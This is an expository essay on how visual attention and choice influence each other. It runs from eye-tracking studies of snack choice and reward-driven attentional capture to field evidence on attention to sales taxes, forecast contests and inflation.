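People comparing two snacks usually look back and forth between them. In 2010 Ian Krajbich, Carrie Armel and Antonio Rangel recorded the eye movements of 39 people making such comparisons. *An uncertainty-based model of the effects of fixation on choice* (2021) describes the design, in which people first rated 70 snacks from −10 to 10 and then chose between pairs of them. They more often chose the snack they had looked at for longer, even when they had given both the same rating.

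Krajbich and colleagues explained this with a model in which evidence builds up until it reaches a limit. Let v_L and v_R be the ratings of the left and right snacks. At each moment the evidence for the left snack changes by

d(v_L − θv_R) + noise, while the person looks left

d(θv_L − v_R) + noise, while the person looks right

Here d sets how fast the evidence changes, and θ, between 0 and 1, is the weight given to the value of the snack the person isn't looking at. If θ is 1, gaze makes no difference. Krajbich and colleagues estimated θ at about 0.3. The person chooses the left snack if the evidence reaches an upper limit and the right snack if it reaches a lower one.

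Suppose the left snack is worth 5 and the right one 6, and someone looks left 60 per cent of the time. With θ at 0.3, the left snack counts for 0.72 of its worth on average, or 3.6, and the right one for 0.58, or 3.48. The evidence therefore drifts slightly towards the worse snack, though it would have drifted towards the better one if the person had looked at both equally.

The model also implies that gaze matters more when both options are good, because there is more value for θ to discount. With two disliked foods, the effect should reverse, because a food's negative value counts in full while a person looks at it. *Fixation patterns in simple choice reflect optimal information sampling* (2021) reports that people choose unpleasant items less often when they look at them for longer. This is good evidence against the idea that looking at a thing makes people like it.

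### Whether people look at what they have already chosen

Choice could also influence gaze. Suppose someone looks at each snack for 0.9 seconds, decides, and then looks at the chosen one for another 0.2 seconds before pressing the button. The chosen snack gets 55 per cent of the looking time, although gaze had no influence on the decision. *Behavioral signatures of post-decisional attention in preferential choice* (Zylberberg, Krajbich and Shadlen, 2026) examines behavioural signs of attention that follows a decision. Krajbich helped develop the gaze-weighted model, so his co-authorship suggests that the question is still open even among its developers.

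People's goals also affect where they look. In *Visual attention modulates the integration of goal-relevant evidence and not value* (2020), people sometimes had to pick the food they liked more and sometimes the one they liked less. The paper concludes that attention serves the current goal, so people look more at the worse food when the task is to pick it. If value itself attracted the eye, they should have looked more at the better food in both cases. This is adjustable weighting, and it means that the v in the gaze-weighted model has to be how well a food fits the task, not simply how good the food is.

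The best way to test whether looking affects choice or choice affects looking is to control where people look. In 2008, Armel and colleagues showed people one of two items for longer than the other. Longer viewing made people 6 to 11 per cent more likely to choose an appealing item and 7 per cent less likely to choose an unpleasant one. Because the experimenters set the times, these differences couldn't have come from people looking longer at what they had already chosen. *The Attentional Drift Diffusion Model of Simple Perceptual Decision-Making* (Tavares, Perona and Rangel, 2017) reports that manipulating attention also shifted choices in tasks that had right answers and didn't depend on what people liked. The effect of attention therefore seems to come from how people gather evidence in general.

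These experiments show that gaze can affect choice, but the effects are modest. They don't show how much of the stronger link in free viewing comes from gaze affecting choice and how much from the reverse.

### Gaze as a way of gathering information

The gaze-weighted model takes eye movements as given. In *Fixation patterns in simple choice reflect optimal information sampling*, Callaway and colleagues ask where people ought to look. They treat each moment of looking as a noisy sample of an item's worth. They then work out approximately which item to sample next and when to stop, using the same reasoning about the value of computation that applies to the chess player. The best items to look at are those that seem good and whose worth is still uncertain.

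Suppose a shopper estimates the values of three snacks as 8, 7 and 2, and is equally uncertain about each. Another look at the third is unlikely to change her choice, so she should compare the first two. If she has only the snacks valued at 8 and 2, an equally large surprise about either could narrow the gap by the same amount, so she has no reason to look more at the better one. Value should therefore guide gaze more strongly with three options than with two. Callaway and colleagues' model accounted reasonably well for how people's eye movements differed between the two cases.

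This may also explain, without θ, why looking at an item longer raises the chance of choosing it. When she pays a snack little attention, her estimate of its value stays close to what she expects of snacks in general, so a longer look tends to raise her estimate if the snack is better than that.

The two accounts differ for mediocre foods. Suppose snacks average 5 and one is worth 3, so it is pleasant but below average. Looking at it for longer makes it more likely to be chosen in the gaze-weighted model, because its value is positive, but less likely in the sampling account, because the shopper learns that it is worse than average. The sampling account can explain why people favour whatever they look at across most foods only if they expect foods to be worse than the ones they see.

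### Colours that used to pay

Brian Anderson, Patryk Laurent and Steven Yantis showed in 2011 that valuable things can attract attention even when attending to them no longer helps. In the first part of their experiment, people searched a ring of coloured circles for a red or green one and reported the direction of a line inside it. One colour usually earned 5 cents and the other usually 1 cent.

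In the second part, people searched for the odd shape out, such as a diamond among circles. Colour no longer mattered, and there were no rewards. On half the trials, one of the other shapes was red or green. People took roughly 15 milliseconds longer to find the target when the colour that had paid well was present, in searches that lasted about two-thirds of a second. The red or green shape didn't stand out, since the other shapes had different colours too.

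Researchers dispute whether reward caused the slowing. People had also spent hundreds of trials looking for the rewarded colours, so a lingering search habit could explain it. Anderson and colleagues found no slowing in people who did the training without rewards. But in 2016 Li Sha and Yuhong Jiang found slowing after training without money, and no significant difference between colours that had earned more and less. Anderson and Madeline Halpern repeated the original design in 2017 with a larger sample. The colour that had earned more slowed people more, and training without rewards produced no slowing.

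An experiment by Mike Le Pelley and colleagues in 2015 avoids the problem, because the colours that signalled reward were never targets. The colour of a distractor showed how much a quick answer would earn on that trial, but looking at the distractor cancelled the reward. People still looked more often at the colour that signalled the larger reward, and lost money by doing so. Practice at searching for the colour can't explain this. A 2020 meta-analysis by Dorottya Rusz and colleagues pooled about 90 studies of distraction by cues linked to reward and found a small average effect, around a third of a standard deviation.

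Both explanations are probably partly right. Practice alone may cause the capture of attention in some versions of the original task, but Le Pelley's result is good evidence that learned value can cause it too. The effect is a form of adjustable weighting, because people acquire it within an hour, but it adjusts slowly and they can't simply switch it off. A rationally inattentive agent would stop attending to a colour as soon as it stopped being worth attending to. These people's behaviour fits Watzl's account of salience better, in which past rewards shape what stands out and present goals only partly override it.

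### Which way the influence runs

Experiments that assign rewards to colours at random give the clearest evidence that value affects attention, because nothing else about a colour can then explain why it attracts attention. They show that value changes which object people process first, but not that a rewarded red looks redder.

The most convincing results for the reverse direction come from experiments that controlled how long people saw an option or whether they had to remember it. Both changed people's choices between otherwise identical options. A noisier or briefer impression was enough to change how good an option seemed, so attention did not need to create value.

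When people look freely, the effect of value on gaze is hard to separate from the effect of gaze on choice. *Visual fixation patterns during economic choice reflect covert valuation processes* (2019) found both effects in the same monkeys. Learned value influenced where they looked, and when they looked at only one picture, they were more likely to choose it, even after the analysis accounted for its value. A small initial preference can therefore draw the eye to an option, and the extra looking can then strengthen the preference. The total time someone spends looking at the option they chose doesn't show how much each effect contributed.

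## Evidence from markets, taxes and forecasters

Laboratory choices between snacks or gambles take seconds and seldom matter much. Shoppers, firms and professional forecasters repeatedly make similar choices with real consequences, so they have a chance to learn what deserves their attention. However, researchers usually can't observe these people's attention directly and have to infer it from what they buy, forecast or say.

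### A tax that shoppers know about but leave out

In most American shops, the price on the shelf doesn't include sales tax, which the cashier adds at the till. Chetty, Looney and Kroft (2009), in *Salience and Taxation*, tested whether shoppers take this tax into account. For three weeks, in a Californian supermarket where the tax was 7.375 per cent, they added tags showing the total with tax under the shelf prices of about 750 cosmetics, deodorants and hair care accessories.

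Sales of the tagged products fell by 7.6 per cent, compared with other toiletries in the shop and with toiletries in two similar shops. If shoppers had already been counting the tax in full, the tags should have made no difference. If they had been ignoring it, the tags should have had the same effect as a price rise of 7.375 per cent. Chetty and colleagues estimated that each 1 per cent rise in price reduced sales of these products by 1.59 per cent. The implied attention to the tax is therefore

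1 − 7.6/(1.59 × 7.375) = 0.35

In other words, shoppers reacted to the tax as if it were about a third of its real size.

Hundreds of new tags might have put shoppers off for other reasons, so Chetty and colleagues also studied beer. American states charge an excise tax on beer that is included in the shelf price, and most also charge a sales tax that is added at the till. Between 1970 and 2003, increases in the excise tax reduced beer drinking far more than similar increases in the sales tax, and the difference remained after three years. The implied attention to the sales tax was 0.06, though this estimate is very imprecise.

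Ignorance of the tax doesn't seem to explain this. Three-quarters of the 91 customers surveyed at the supermarket knew the tax rate to within half a percentage point, and the typical customer knew, for seven of eight products, whether the tax applied. If the tags had taught people about the tax, sales of neighbouring toiletries should have fallen too, and the effect should have lasted after the tags came down, but neither happened.

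Shoppers may still have had a good reason to ignore the tax, since ignoring it costs them little. Suppose a woman would spend $1,000 on something without tax, and would buy 1 per cent less for each 1 per cent added to the price. If she ignores a 10 per cent tax, she buys about $100 too much. These extra purchases are worth on average about 5 per cent less to her than she pays, so she loses about $5. By the same reasoning, someone who spends $10 on cosmetics and ignores the supermarket's tax loses about 4 cents.

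Chetty and colleagues acknowledge that they can't tell from their data whether shoppers ignored the tax because working it out wasn't worth the effort, used a rough rule, or attended to whatever the tag displayed. People who shop every week have plenty of practice, but a loss of 4 cents is too small for them to learn much from.

### Whether a larger tax gets more attention

If people weigh effort against loss, they should attend more to a larger tax. Taubinsky and Rees-Jones (2018), in *Attention Variation and Welfare*, tested this with 2,998 people across the United States. Participants gave the highest tag price they would pay for each of 20 household products, such as cleaning supplies. Some faced no tax, some their city's normal tax, and some three times that tax. Everyone then priced the same products again with no tax. About a quarter of participants received $20 to spend, and one of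 their choices could lead to a real purchase, so they had reason to answer honestly.

Suppose someone would pay at most $10.80 for a product with no tax. With an 8 per cent tax, they should accept a tag price of at most $10. If they accept a tag price as high as $10.60, they are treating the tax as if it were about a quarter of its actual size.

| Setting | Average tax rate | Implied attention | Standard error |
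|---|---|---|---|
| Toiletries in the supermarket | 7.4% | 0.35 | 0.18 |
| Beer across American states | 4.3% | 0.06 | 0.67 |
| Online experiment, normal tax | 7.3% | 0.25 | 0.10 |
| Online experiment, triple tax | 22% | 0.48 | 0.04 |

(The first two standard errors, which measure how imprecise the estimates are, are Taubinsky and Rees-Jones's approximations.)

Attention nearly doubled when the tax tripled. It was also higher for products that people valued at $5 to $10 than for those they valued at less, even among the same person's choices. Ignorance of the rate again explains little, since people guessed their local tax rate to be 7.05 per cent on average and the true average was 7.32 per cent.

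These estimates leave out the 29 per cent of participants who misunderstood which tax applied, a mistake that was more common in the triple-tax group. Including them lowers estimated attention to 0.11 for the normal tax and 0.29 for the triple tax, but the difference remains. Taubinsky and Rees-Jones also note that people may have attended to the triple tax because it surprised them, in which case the effect might fade. But people might attend more once they have had time to change their habits.

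Attention rises less than a simple model predicts. Tripling a tax makes ignoring it nine times as harmful, because the shopper overbuys by three times as much and loses three times as much on each extra purchase. In Gabaix's sparse model, the gap between a person's attention and full attention is inversely proportional to this harm. If attention starts at 0.25, the gap is 0.75 and should shrink to about 0.08 when the tax triples. Attention should therefore rise to about 0.92, but the observed figure is 0.48.

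But this calculation assumes that everyone is alike, and the participants differed. Taubinsky and Rees-Jones later asked them whether they would have chosen higher tag prices if there had been no tax. In the normal-tax group, the 38 per cent who said no had given the tax no detectable weight, while the 6 per cent who said yes had given it roughly full weight. If some people find working out the tax easy and others find it a great nuisance, average attention can rise slowly even if each person weighs effort against loss correctly.

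The answers also suggest that many people knew whether they had taken the tax into account. We would expect this if they had chosen to ignore it, but people can also realise afterwards that they forgot.

Laboratory studies are less consistent on whether people attend more to larger taxes. Taubinsky and Rees-Jones cite an experiment by Abeler and Jäger in which people underreacted to complicated changes in an artificial income tax, whether the changes were large or small. Feldman and colleagues found no significant difference between Princeton students' attention to an 8 per cent and a 22 per cent sales tax, but with only 227 students they could easily have missed an effect as large as the one found online.

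In Dean and Neligh's task with coloured balls, much larger rewards raised accuracy only modestly. The response to taxes looks stronger, although the two scales are hard to compare. One possible reason is that most people can roughly add a tax once they think of it, whereas telling 49 balls from 51 takes careful counting however large the reward.

### Forecasters who choose when to update

Professional forecasters are paid to follow the economy, so they probably know about a published figure even when they don't use it. In *Incentive-Driven Inattention*, Giacomini, Gaglianone and colleagues (2019) studied 11 years of a survey by Brazil's central bank. The survey had an average of about 85 forecasters, who could revise their forecasts of the current month's inflation on any working day.

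Once a month, on a day announced in advance, the forecasts in the system counted towards a contest. The bank later named the five most accurate institutions, which often used the result in their advertising. An official inflation figure covering much of the same period came out the day after the forecasts were counted. Accuracy was therefore most valuable the day before useful information was easiest to get.

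About 10 per cent of forecasters revised their forecasts on an ordinary day, compared with 42 per cent on the day of the contest. The next day the share fell back to roughly its usual level, although revisions made that day improved accuracy much more than those made for the contest. Forecasters hardly ever revised on both days. They also responded to smaller incentives. They were about 11 percentage points more likely to revise on Fridays, when the bank collected forecasts for a widely read weekly summary.

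This timing makes sense if revising takes effort and forecasters mainly want to be right when accuracy matters. But it doesn't show that they calculated the costs and benefits each month, because someone who always submits work just before a deadline would behave in much the same way. Revisions are also an imperfect measure of attention, because a forecaster could follow prices every day and enter a new number only for the contest.

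There is some evidence that the contest also made forecasters work harder. When they revised, their accuracy improved slightly more on contest days than on ordinary days, even after Giacomini and colleagues controlled for the time since each forecaster's last revision. Using a model of rational inattention, Giacomini and colleagues attribute about 70 per cent of the overall contest-day gain in accuracy to more people revising and 30 per cent to closer attention. The model assumes that forecasters choose their attention optimally once they decide to revise, so this split is not evidence that they do.

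The model also implies that forecasts would be most accurate if the bank held the contest on the day the official figure came out. If so, the contest encourages forecasters to pay attention a day too early.

### Attention to inflation

Inflation matters more to households and firms at some times than at others. Bracha and Tang (2025), in *Inflation Levels and (In)Attention*, measure inattention by how many people answer "Don't know" when asked about current inflation, and by how wrong the other answers are. In American and European surveys, they find that people pay more attention when inflation is higher. Pfäuti (2025), in *The Inflation Attention Threshold and Inflation Surges*, estimates that attention doubles once inflation passes 4 per cent. He also finds that supply disruptions raise inflation more, and for longer, above that threshold. People's attention to inflation may therefore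 affect inflation itself, unlike the farmer's attention to how dry her fields were.

Weber, Candia and colleagues (2025), in *Tell Me Something I Don't Already Know*, use randomised experiments to measure attention. They give some people published information, such as the latest inflation rate, and see how much it changes their expectations. People who already know the figure should hardly react.

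In 2018, when American inflation was close to 2 per cent, giving people information about inflation changed their expectations substantially. If two people's initial expectations were 10 percentage points apart, their later answers would typically be about 8.5 points apart without the information and about 2 points apart with it. As inflation rose after 2021, the same kind of information had much less effect. Firms in New Zealand reacted strongly when inflation was low, while the short-term expectations of firms in Uruguay, where inflation was around 8 per cent, didn't react. In Italy, firms in a long-running survey reacted less as inflation rose.

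Weber and colleagues conclude that people already knew more about inflation when it was high, and give two possible reasons. People may have looked for information because inflation seemed more volatile and therefore more worth following, or they may have come across it more easily because the news covered inflation more. An experimenter can raise a reward without making the task easier, but when inflation rises, the stakes and the supply of news rise together. The large changes in attention to inflation therefore don't show that people respond more strongly to stakes outside the laboratory than in it.

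One way to reduce this problem is to compare people who live through the same events but have different amounts at stake. Link, Peichl and colleagues (2025), in *Attention to the Macroeconomy*, asked German households and firms what came to mind when they thought about their economic situation. The question didn't mention inflation, so it didn't prompt people to think of it.

| Date | German inflation | Households that mentioned inflation | Firms that mentioned inflation |
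|---|---|---|---|
| December 2020 | −0.3% | 5% | 7% |
| September 2022 | Nearly 10% | 53% | 66% |
| December 2024 | About 2% | 33% | 21% |

Energy prices caused much of this inflation, so households that heated their homes with fuels such as gas or oil had more at stake. They were 7.6 percentage points more likely to mention inflation than other households. Firms that spent a large share of revenue on energy were 6.1 points more likely to mention it than other firms. Rational inattention predicts the direction of these differences, but they are small compared with the change over time.

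Past experience mattered about as much. People old enough to remember the oil crises of the 1970s were 6.5 points more likely to mention inflation, after Link and colleagues controlled for income, heating and other circumstances. This could partly reflect age, but people who had lost income or wealth to inflation were also 5.7 points more likely to mention it, even after the researchers controlled for age. Households still mentioned inflation often after it had fallen back to about 2 per cent, although high energy prices gave them some reason to.

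The evidence is mixed on whether people who pay more attention to inflation have better-founded expectations, as they should if they use information well. Link and colleagues found that people with inflation on their minds followed more news about it, but during the surge their expectations moved further from those of professional forecasters and those implied by financial market prices. Weber and colleagues found that European households that said they paid more attention had expectations closer to the recent inflation rate, which was 8.6 per cent in January 2023.

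The two findings are compatible because they use different standards. Someone who follows the news closely and expects current inflation to continue will have an expectation close to the latest figure but far from a forecast that inflation will soon fall. Link and colleagues also found that households thinking about inflation were more likely to explain their expectations by recent events and inflation rates, and less likely to mention the distant past.
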